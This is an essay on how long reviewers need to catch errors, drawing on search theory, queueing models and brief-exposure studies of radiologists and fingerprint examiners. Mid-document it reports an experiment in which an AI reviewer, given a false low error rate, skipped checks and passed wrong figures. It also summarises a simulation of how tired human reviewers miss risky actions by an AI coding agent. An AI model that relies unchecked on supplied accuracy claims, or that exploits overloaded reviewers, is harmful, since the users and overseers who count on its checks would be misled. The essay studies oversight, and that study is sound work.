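Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, worked out how the value of information depends on its quantity when there are two possible states of the world and evidence accumulates as in the drift diffusion model. The marginal value starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As the price of information rises, a buyer buys less and then abruptly stops. Anyone who buys information spends, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake. Demand is highest when the buyer is most uncertain, which fits the difference between the 1% and the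 4.8% error rates.

A brief review is especially unhelpful when the reviewer can only approve or reject. Chade and Schlee give an example with the same type of evidence in which the decision-maker sets an amount and can adjust it by degrees, and there even the first moment of observation has value. A reviewer who can reduce a loan by a few per cent might therefore benefit from a slight doubt that would be useless to one who can only approve or refuse it.

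Whitmeyer also proves a contrasting result, in which the first small amount of information is always worth something and each further amount adds no more value than the one before. This result assumes that the amount of information is measured by how far beliefs move on average, using entropy for instance, and that the decision-maker gets the most useful information of any given amount. The proof relies on the decision-maker being able to take a strong signal some of the time and none otherwise, instead of a weak signal every time.

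Reviewers can do the same with their time. If the hypothetical reviewer with 100 files and two minutes spends 1.2 seconds on each file, the review saves nothing. Spending five seconds on each of 24 files and approving the other 76 unread saves about 22 minutes, under the assumptions above.

A brief review can also be useful if more information will follow. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) argues that a promise of free information later gives a small early amount some value, because the two together may change the decision. A first reviewer's faint suspicion could matter in this way if it reaches a second reviewer, but only if the first can record it in some way other than approving or rejecting.

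### When finding an error settles the matter

In all these examples the reviewer forms a suspicion and has to decide whether it is strong enough. Other errors, such as a typing mistake in a total, can take a while to find but need little judgment once the reviewer has compared the total with the source. Search theory deals with this kind of task.

The theory dates from the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and colleagues worked on hunting submarines for the US Navy. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, lists later uses that include the search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966. Koopman's original solution used an exponential law of detection. If each short glimpse has the same chance of success, however many have failed before it, the chance of still having missed the target shrinks by the same fraction every minute. After V minutes,

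chance of having found an error that is there = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. With κ at 5 minutes, the chance is 18% after one minute, 33% after two, 63% after five and 86% after ten. Each minute adds less than the one before.

The law fits a reviewer who looks at pages at random without keeping track of which ones they have covered. Someone who reads a 40-page file in order, at a page a minute, is certain to reach the faulty page within 40 minutes, while someone who picks pages at random at the same pace has a 63% chance of reaching it in that time.

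Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the law to people checking AI drafts and counts every cost in minutes. A draft contains an error with probability q. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later on. Checking for V minutes leads to an expected total of

V + q [R (1 − exp(−V/κ)) + c exp(−V/κ)]

Checking should go on as long as another minute saves more than a minute. The rate of saving is (q (c − R)/κ) exp(−V/κ), which falls steadily as V grows. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

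V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, the best checking time is zero, because even the first moment saves less than it costs.

Lijo's worked case has κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, so q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. With an error rate of 5%, the best check lasts 5 × ln(5.9), about 9 minutes, and finds 83% of the errors. This cuts the expected total time from 30 minutes to about 14. The first minute of checking saves more than five minutes, but a tenth minute would save less than one.

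As an AI system improves, a tenfold fall in its error rate shortens the best check by 2.3κ, here 11.5 minutes, provided the rate stays above q†. Throughout that range, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking, because a reviewer who knows the error rate checks less as the drafts get better. Better drafts therefore make the work faster, but the share with errors after checking falls only once the error rate is so low that checking is no longer worthwhile. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes 352 consecutive checked drafts without an error.

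These exact figures depend on the exponential law. When Lijo tried other detection curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. But for any detection curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much, and so underestimates its error rate, checks for the same time or less and lets through as many errors or more. With the exponential law and κ = 5, someone who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and loses 33.5 minutes overall, if the true rate is above 8.5%. Someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

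### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested the effect of a false belief on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, with either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth making when the error rate was above 4.5%.

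When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. It made no lookups in three-quarters of the reviews at 2%, and checked every line in every review at 10% and above. The formula for V* implies a gradual increase in lookups, but 96% of the reviews had either none or nine. Partial checks would have had some value, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate test.

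Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 draft briefs, 30% of which were wrong, but told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when the reviewer was told the true rate. Under the stated time values, giving the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors that got through.

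The whole loss came from the reviewer not looking up the lines that exposed wrong figures, since it corrected the figure whenever it did. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

If the error rate had really been 3%, skipping the full check would have been correct, so the reviewer reasoned fairly well from a wrong number. The experiment involved one model, whose instructions stated the costs, and Lijo draws no direct conclusions from it about people. But many human reviewers also have only a vendor's accuracy figure to rely on, and that figure may come from easier cases than the ones they review.

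### Why the two models disagree about a brief look

Under signal detection, the first moment of a review can be worth nothing, whereas in Lijo's search model it is worth more than any later moment. In the signal detection example, every look produces some evidence, but evidence from a brief look hardly ever reaches the threshold likelihood ratio of 4.95. In the search model, a one-minute look at a wrong draft produces proof that it is wrong 18% of the time and nothing the other 82%. Sound drafts never produce a finding, so a finding has an infinite likelihood ratio and passes any threshold, however short the review. Spending more time only makes a finding more likely.

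Search therefore does not meet Chade and Schlee's condition on the evidence. In one of their examples, which has the same structure, a signal can appear in only one of two states and is very unlikely to appear when there is little information. Seeing the signal still makes the decision-maker certain of the state, so even the smallest amount of information has value.

Reviewers sometimes report errors that aren't there, and even a few false alarms can change whether a short review is worth making. Suppose a one-minute look finds 18% of errors and also flags 1% of sound items. A finding then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and at the earlier error rate of 1%, with costs of 20 and 1, acting on it removes about 13% of the expected loss. If the look flags 5% of sound items instead, the ratio is 3.6. That is below the 4.95 needed to justify acting, so the reviewer should ignore the finding, and the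 look is worth nothing. Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, and Richardson still listed false targets among the unsolved problems of search theory in 1986.

A figure that differs from the company's own accounts is close to proof of an error, so even a brief check of one line may be worthwhile. A faint shadow on a scan is closer to the signal detection case. Many reviews have to look for both kinds of error, and ten seconds can be worthwhile for catching a wrong date but useless for judging a doubtful diagnosis.

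The search model also assumes that searching starts at once. A reviewer who has to open a file and find the right page finds no errors for the first few seconds, much as before the onset time. In Lijo's worked case with an error rate of 1%, the best check lasts about 50 seconds and saves a net 4 seconds compared with not checking, so spending five seconds opening the file would cancel the benefit. At 5%, the check saves a net of more than 15 minutes, so the time spent opening the file hardly matters.

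### When reviewer time is scarce

Both models so far assign the same cost to every minute of review. But when an office has more items than its reviewers can handle, time spent on one item leaves less for the others. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states that the number of items multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, some items get no review or each gets a shorter one, and more errors go undetected.

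Naito presents the limit as a hypothesis and does not estimate its values, but cites evidence from patent offices. Examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the volume keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years.

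When a reviewer has too little time, the best way to divide it depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes for 200 items. Under the exponential law with κ = 5, spending two minutes on each item finds 33% of the errors, while spending nine minutes on each of 44 items finds only 18%. Spreading the time across all the items is better here, but it was worse for the reviewer with two minutes for 100 files, because the first second on each file produced nothing.

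Time spent on one item also delays the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with a standard formula for a single queue in which items arrive at random:

average wait = (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + variability) / 2) × average time per item

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on the work, and variability is the variance of the time per item divided by the square of the average time. If an item arrives every ten minutes on average and each takes exactly nine, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is about 40 minutes. Half a minute more on each item raises ρ to 0.95 and the average wait to about 90 minutes.

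Bartolucci and Vivo derive from this that it is rational for a reviewer under pressure to let more low-risk items through unchecked and to check the risky ones more briefly. Lijo's formula gives a similar answer if it includes delay. When every minute of checking also causes a minute of delay elsewhere, the best check in the worked case shrinks from about 9 minutes to 5.4. Some of the time saved is lost again, because some missed errors come back later as corrections and join the same queue. Bartolucci and Vivo's argument is mathematical, and they did not observe reviewers at work.

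If reviewers tire, they can even catch more errors when they are sent fewer items. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and passed those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, while the others went ahead without review. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

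When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best threshold, it sent 72% of all actions to review, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through. For a reviewer who began to tire after ten reviews, the software sent 64% of actions at the best threshold, and 56% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 69% under full review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. A simulated reviewer who never tired would have caught every dangerous action under full review, so the advantage of sending fewer actions depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

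## Brief-exposure experiments: what experts see in under two seconds

In *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search* (1975), Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds each, too short a time for a deliberate search. The radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) reports that the radiologists' sensitivity (d′) was about 1, compared with 2.5 when they could look for as long as they liked.

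Later experiments mostly follow the same plan. The reader looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. An image appears, usually for 250 or 500 milliseconds, and then a mask replaces it, often a plain white shape with the same outline. The mask stops the eye and brain from working on the image after it has gone. The reader then rates how likely the image is to be abnormal, from 0 to 100, and in many experiments also clicks on the place where the fault is most likely to be. Only the image is timed, so readers can take as long as they want to answer.

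In *The gist of the abnormal* (2013), Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) for between 250 and 2,000 milliseconds. "Gist" is their word for the overall impression that forms before any search. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, give the radiologists' d′ as about 0.7 at the shortest exposure and about 1 at the longest. People without medical training were at chance. If evidence had arrived at a constant rate, then by the square-root law, eight times the viewing time would have raised the radiologists' d′ to about 2. Most of the evidence a glance could provide evidently arrived within the first quarter of a second.

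Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, also beat chance on briefly shown images of cervical cells. Raat and colleagues list similar results for prostate images and three-dimensional breast scans.

### A signal spread across the breast

In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested whether experts detect cancer in a glimpse by happening to look straight at the tumour. They ran four experiments with 49 breast-imaging specialists, most of whom read several thousand cases a year. All the images came from 120 pairs of mammograms. Half were normal, and the rest contained subtle masses or distortions averaging 18 millimetres across. The researchers left out obvious cancers and calcifications because noticing a bright white spot in half a second would be unremarkable.

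When both breasts came from the same woman, the radiologists detected abnormalities with a d′ of 1.14, but they apparently could not locate them. They also had to click on the most likely location of the abnormality, and 21% of their clicks landed in the right area, which was not significantly different from the 18% expected from random clicks.

Asymmetry between the breasts could signal an abnormality without showing where it is. To test this, Evans and colleagues paired breasts from different women, and d′ fell to 0.66, still above chance. When the radiologists saw only one breast, d′ was 1.16. They therefore did not need symmetry to detect abnormalities, though it may help.

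More surprisingly, the radiologists could also distinguish normal mammograms from those of a healthy breast in a woman with cancer in the other breast, with a d′ of 0.59. Even patches of tumour-free tissue showing about an eighth of a breast gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. Independent pieces of evidence combine by the same square-root rule as independent moments of viewing, so eight such patches would give a d′ √8 times as large, or 0.9 to 1.1, which is close to what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts.

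Evans and colleagues also filtered the images to find out what kind of visual information mattered. The radiologists' d′ was 1.06 for unaltered images, about 0.96 when only the fine texture (high spatial frequencies) remained, and 0.26 when only the broad areas of light and dark (low spatial frequencies) remained. In everyday scenes, by contrast, people usually pick up the coarse information first. Dense breast tissue, a known risk factor for cancer, did not seem to explain the signal, because other radiologists' density ratings had almost no correlation with the abnormality ratings.

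### Whether readers know where the fault is

Carrigan and colleagues doubted that radiologists could detect an abnormality with no idea of its location. A click just outside the tumour counts as a miss, although it shows that the reader knew roughly where to look. Some correct "abnormal" answers are lucky guesses, and readers who guess should not be expected to find the tumour. Also, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that no difference exists.

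Lucky guesses alone cannot explain the low scores. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion, a reader catches 69% of abnormal images and wrongly calls 31% of normal ones abnormal. Suppose this reader either sees the tumour or guesses. The reader would produce those two rates by seeing 55% of the tumours and answering "abnormal" to 31% of the remaining images. About 63% of the clicks, including random hits, should then land in the right area, but only 21% did in the first experiment.

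A more serious possibility is that some clicks scored as wrong were near misses. Carrigan and colleagues showed 12 experienced readers 160 single-breast mammograms, half of them containing a mass, for 250 or 1,000 milliseconds. Many of the clicks scored as wrong still contained rough information about location, and readers did better when the tissue was less dense. But the masses averaged 27 millimetres, about 50% larger than those in the 2016 experiments, and half of them were deliberately easy to see. A glance can therefore give a rough location for a conspicuous mass. The evidence is weaker for subtle masses, and readers shown a healthy opposite breast had no tumour there to locate.

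### Mammograms taken before the cancer was visible

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, looked for the signal in mammograms taken two years before a woman's cancer was diagnosed. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 single-breast images, in five groups of 40, for half a second each. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The d′ column below shows values calculated from the AUCs using the bell-curve model.

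| Images compared with normal ones | Median AUC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| Earlier image, signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Earlier image, no visible signs | 0.56 | 0.2 |

For earlier images without visible signs, 20 of the 23 readers had an AUC above 0.5. This is good evidence that the group did better than chance, but it does not show that each of those 20 could. With 40 images of each kind, a single reader needs an AUC of about 0.63 for luck to be an unlikely explanation, and only two readers reached that. The group result held when Brennan and colleagues removed the two images with the highest average ratings, so it did not depend on one or two unusual images.

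It is debatable whether noticing this signal counts as catching an error. A high rating is useful if the proposal under review is "this woman has a raised risk of cancer". But the proposal "this image shows no tumour" is correct for these earlier images, so rejecting it would be a false alarm.

The sessions lasted 25 to 40 minutes, so each half-second view of an image took up an average of 7.5 to 12 seconds of the specialist's working time, even without any search.

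### Fingerprints and faces at two seconds

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a suspect and decide whether the same finger made both. Their training stresses slow, careful analysis. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) showed 20 qualified examiners and 20 students pairs of prints for either two seconds or sixty, with a scrambled image before and after each pair. A third of the pairs matched, a third were similar prints from different people, found by a database search, and the rest were paired at random.

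The examiners averaged roughly 77% correct at two seconds and 96% at sixty, while the students went from about 61% to 68%. Examiners were also far better than students at rejecting the similar-looking pairs after two seconds, although most examiners had said informally that they could not match prints accurately in that time.

Thompson and Tangen conclude that much of the examiners' skill is fast and does not depend on deliberate reasoning. But an extra 58 seconds of viewing removed more than four-fifths of the examiners' mistakes and helped them nearly three times as much as it helped the students, so expertise apparently made the added time more valuable.

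Forensic face examiners seem to depend even more on time. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared them with students and with seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. Given two seconds to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, the examiners did no better than the students. They outperformed the students only when they had thirty seconds. The super-recognisers were already highly accurate at two seconds.

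In a separate test with twenty difficult pairs, examiners and a larger group of super-recognisers were about equally accurate. The examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the test and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. The super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person" and were highly confident in some of their wrong answers, while the examiners never made a highly confident false match. In a criminal case, a confident false match could help convict an innocent person.

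The minimum useful time therefore differs between people who do equally well without a time limit. Experienced people also lose accuracy when they hurry. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* reports that pathologists and novices traded accuracy for speed in similar ways when judging images of single cells.

### What a d′ of 1 means in a screening clinic

In the mammogram experiments, half or more of the images typically came from women who had cancer or would develop it. Evans and colleagues put the share of women with cancer in actual screening at about 0.3%. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion glances at 10,000 images in each setting. The catch rate is 69% and the false-alarm rate is 31%, since z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5.

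| | Laboratory, 50% abnormal | Screening, 0.3% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 5,000 × 0.69 = 3,450 | 30 × 0.69 = 21 |
| Misses | 1,550 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5,000 × 0.31 = 1,550 | 9,970 × 0.31 = 3,091 |
| Correct approvals | 3,450 | 6,879 |
| Share of rejected images that are abnormal | 69% | 0.7% |
| Share of approved images that are abnormal | 31% | 0.13% |

The glance adds information in both settings. In screening, it cuts the error rate among approved images by more than half, from 0.3% to 0.13%. But this requires recalling nearly a third of all women, and only about one in 150 of them has cancer. By the rule for the best criterion, this would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were more than about 330 times as bad as a false alarm.

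North American screening recalls only about 10% of women, so matching it would require a stricter criterion. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a reader with a d′ of 1 would catch 39% of the cancers, or 12 of the 30. Ordinary screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers, according to Evans and colleagues, so it would catch 21 to 24 of the 30. At a 10% recall rate, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2, close to the 1.9 that Raat and colleagues cite for laboratory reading without a time limit.

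These calculations assume that d′ stays the same when cancers become rare, but the criterion would probably change. Raat and colleagues told their radiologists that half the images came from women who had cancer or would develop it, and asked them to be liberal in calling images abnormal. Readers who expect almost every image to be normal are likely to call far fewer abnormal.

### Whether half a second is enough

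Many experienced radiologists can detect cancer in a mammogram better than chance after seeing it for half a second. But that first impression is a poor basis for clearing a mammogram as normal, partly because it is unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart, seeing each image for half a second. Individual AUCs for distinguishing cancers from normal images ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. Readers who did well the first time tended to do well again, but they often gave high ratings to different images. Only 13 of the 39 met the usual minimum standard for agreement with their own earlier ratings, and readers agreed with each other even less.

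Readers' first impressions were also much less informative when an image seemed normal than when it seemed suspicious. The 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious included, on average, 11 cancers and two normal mammograms. The 20 rated least suspicious included five cancers and four normal mammograms, much as a random selection would. The remaining images in each group were earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. The set may exaggerate the problem, because at least one radiologist had missed each of these cancers in real screening. Even so, a reviewer who approves an image because nothing seemed wrong at first glance is relying on the less trustworthy kind of first impression.

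More viewing time does not necessarily help if the reader still goes by first impressions. Raat and colleagues showed 16 radiologists images for half a second and let another 11 look for as long as they wanted. They told the second group to go with their gut feeling and not to search. That group took 5.5 seconds per image on average, including the time to give a rating. Their d′ was somewhat higher, but their AUC was not clearly better. The two groups saw partly different images, so a small benefit is hard to rule out. Untrained students performed at chance with and without the time limit.

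It is unclear how much experience people need before a glance becomes informative. In the 2023 study, years of reading mammograms did not predict performance, though readers with more screening cases per week were slightly better at spotting cancers. For fingerprints, *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* reports that trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as experts with 17.5 years. New trainees, with six months or less, were no better than novices at distinguishing matching prints from similar ones, but they were more reluctant to declare a match.

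Some of the learning may be faster. *Holistic processing requires expertise, but expertise may develop rapidly* reports that people began to perceive items as wholes after 200 training trials, at least for certain tasks. The study tested how people perceive the items, so it does not show that 200 trials would teach anyone to recognise a subtle cancer.

### A first impression as a guide to a longer look

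None of these researchers proposes replacing a full reading with a half-second look. Kundel and Nodine theorized that experts use the first impression to decide where to search. Kundel and colleagues later found that experts' eyes landed on 67% of breast cancers within the first second, according to Carrigan and colleagues. Evans and colleagues suggest that readers could also use the signal as a warning to search more thoroughly, even when it does not point to any location.

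A clinic could also record the first impression separately. Brennan and colleagues suggest sending an image to a second reader when the first reader judged it abnormal at a glance but found nothing on the full reading. This would help only if the first impression contained information that the reader missed or discarded during the full reading.

Some evidence suggests that a brief glance adds information to a normal reading. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, had 19 radiologists assess 60 cases both at half a second and under normal conditions. The average AUC was 0.77 for the glance and 0.90 for the normal reading. Among the cancer cases, the two sets of ratings were essentially uncorrelated. Multiplying the two ratings raised the radiologists' AUC by about 3% on average, and only two of the 19 did worse. But among normal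 cases, higher first-impression ratings went with slightly higher suspicion in the normal reading, so the glance may also contribute to false alarms.

In a second experiment, the researchers combined half-second ratings with the score of a deep-learning tool for detecting cancer. The tool alone had an AUC of 0.79, and adding the average rating of 53 radiologists raised it to 0.88. With only 80 cases, the margins of error were wide, and a clinic could not easily obtain an average over 53 specialists. When the radiologists' ratings were added individually, those of 34 of the 53 improved the tool's performance.

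Averaging across readers makes first impressions much more dependable. In the 2023 study, ratings averaged across all 39 readers were almost identical in the two rounds, with a reliability of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But collecting 39 glances at the pace of Brennan and colleagues' sessions would take five to eight minutes of specialists' time per image.

Setting priorities from a glance requires less accuracy than making decisions from it. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1 marks the most suspicious fifth of 10,000 screening images for an extra reading. That fifth would contain about 17 of the 30 cancers, and the extra reading could clear most of the roughly 2,000 healthy women in it. The other 13 cancers would be among the remaining images, so those would still need their ordinary reading.

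## Search experiments: how long scans and luggage images need

After the first impression, a reader moves their eyes over the image, decides whether anything they find is a fault, and eventually stops. They can miss a fault at any of these steps, and extra time helps more with some steps than others.

### Where misses happen

Wu and Wolfe (2019) report in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that people move their eyes about four times a second and take in only a small area with each look. For faint lung nodules (small round spots that can be early cancers), the most useful area had a radius of 3.5 degrees, or about 4 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. A chest X-ray that fills 30 by 35 degrees of the reader's view would take at least 27 looks to cover, or about seven seconds, even if no two looks overlapped.

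In practice, looks overlap, partly because people don't remember well where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would look. Koopman's search law implies that if looks landed completely at random, seven seconds would cover 63% of the X-ray, and covering 95% would take about 20 seconds. Experts save some of this time by skipping places where faults rarely occur.

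People can look at a fault without noticing it. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains that the researchers sorted the misses by whether the clinician's eyes had rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for more or less than 600 milliseconds.

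| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never rested near the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | Rested there for less than 600 milliseconds | 25% |
| Decision error | Rested there for longer | 45% |

More searching could have prevented the search errors, but readers had already looked at about seven in ten of the nodules they missed. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reviews work in which readers looked at missed nodules for an average of 3.1 seconds. They may have recognised these as possible nodules and dismissed them, although a long look does not prove it.

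The proportions of search and recognition errors among misses vary with the type of image. A CT scan is a stack of slices through the body, which the reader scrolls through. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on CT, though that part contained 75% of the nodules. In virtual colonography, the reader "flies" through a three-dimensional picture of the bowel. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search errors were almost absent there and most misses were recognition errors. Slowing the flight would help only if it made readers more likely to recognise what they saw.

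What readers are looking for also affects what they notice. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty did not notice it. They spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, and their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second.

### Making radiologists read faster

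Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) measured how fast five radiologists usually reported CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, then gave each of them 12 scans to report at that pace and another 12, of similar complexity, to report twice as fast. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five missed more when they hurried.

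Because the researchers assigned the scans at random and balanced them for difficulty, harder cases are unlikely to explain the result. The size of the effect is much less certain. If the 120 reports are treated as independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and even that range is too narrow because the reports came from only five radiologists. The main result also covers only misses, so without a false-alarm rate we can't tell whether the hurried radiologists saw less or demanded more evidence.

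In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to the normal workload. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* notes that radiologists under pressure at work have options that the experiment removed, such as putting a complex case aside until they are less tired.

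An earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues gave a milder result. Fourteen radiologists reported ninety images in three batches, each at a different speed. Nearly all coped with half their original time, and they raised fewer false alarms under time pressure, which suggests that at least some became more reluctant to report an abnormality. They also said they could not have kept up that pace.

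### What hospital records add

Hospital records cover far more readings than these experiments, but nobody assigns the reading times at random. As in experiments where people choose when to stop, the slow readings may be the hard ones. A scan with an obvious abnormality also takes longer because the reader has to measure and describe it, and in those cases long times go with successful detection.

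Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, dealt with the second problem by timing only scans that the radiologist had reported as clear. They used records of 5,191 bowel scans read by seven radiologists at two hospitals. Radiologists who spent longer on clear scans than their colleagues at the same hospital found more polyps (growths that can become cancer). The effect was small, with each 16% of extra time associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate.

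Comparing the two hospitals suggests the opposite. Clear scans took 17.4 minutes on average at one and 34.6 at the other, yet the faster hospital confirmed polyps in 12.2% of its patients and the slower one in 9.5%. The hospitals may have differed in their patients, their software, or the time they spent on organs other than the bowel. Similar differences could also explain the results of a comparison of seven radiologists.

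Detection also fell over the day. Radiologists found confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read and in 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. Faster reading cannot fully explain the decline, because detection fell at both hospitals but reading times shortened at only one. Obaro and colleagues suspect fatigue, but they cannot rule out that staff had flagged urgent cases to be read first.

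Other records show no link between time and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared reports with and without discrepancies. CT scans had taken 25.8 minutes when the report contained a discrepancy and 25.0 when it did not, and X-rays had taken 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. But the study had only 27 CT scans, and times varied by more than 15 minutes, so it could easily have missed a real difference of several minutes. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* covers a review by Muroff and Berlin, who complain that much of this research rests on a few radiologists reading a limited number of images.

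### How long people take

Airport screeners look at a bag for 3 to 5 seconds on average and radiologists look at an X-ray for 30 to 90 seconds, according to figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that a radiologist in Norway spends 30 to 60 seconds on a screening mammogram. CT scans take much longer. Four radiologists in a British lung-screening trial averaged 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per scan when they read alone, and 6.2 to 8.6 minutes when a trained radiographer also read the scan, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*.

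AI is changing these times by sorting the images first. In German breast screening, software tagged 57% of examinations as normal before a radiologist read them. It also had a "safety net", which prompted radiologists to recheck examinations they had judged clear but the software had rated highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, gives a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those that set off the safety net.

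The readings may have been short because the tagged images were easy, because the radiologists trusted the tag, or both. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some programmes have gone further and dropped the human reading of low-risk images. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women. Cases that the software rated as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Workload fell by 63.6%, and the programme found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled more women, 5.5% instead of 4.8%.

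### Why people miss rare targets

Most images in real screening contain no target, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Those displays were artificial, but *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* reports the same pattern for guns and knives in bags assembled from real X-ray images, where misses rose from 18% to 40%.

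Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of examinations showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

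The settings differed in more than rarity. The laboratory session took about three hours, or 1.8 minutes per case, which may have been more time than the radiologists could spend on each case in the clinic. They also knew they were in a study.

One explanation for the low-prevalence effect is that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average shift in criterion (1.8 standard deviations) when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback was nearly always that there had been no target. Small studies showed the biggest shifts, so the average may be too high. More than half of the eligible comparisons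 lacked usable data.

Another explanation is that people stop too early. They answer "absent" faster when targets are rare, so they may give up before reaching the target. How soon they give up also depends on how quickly they found recent targets. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments that used an eye tracker to insert targets into displays after a set delay. When targets appeared after two seconds, people abandoned the empty displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than they otherwise did. Someone who has recently found only obvious faults may therefore stop before finding a subtle one.

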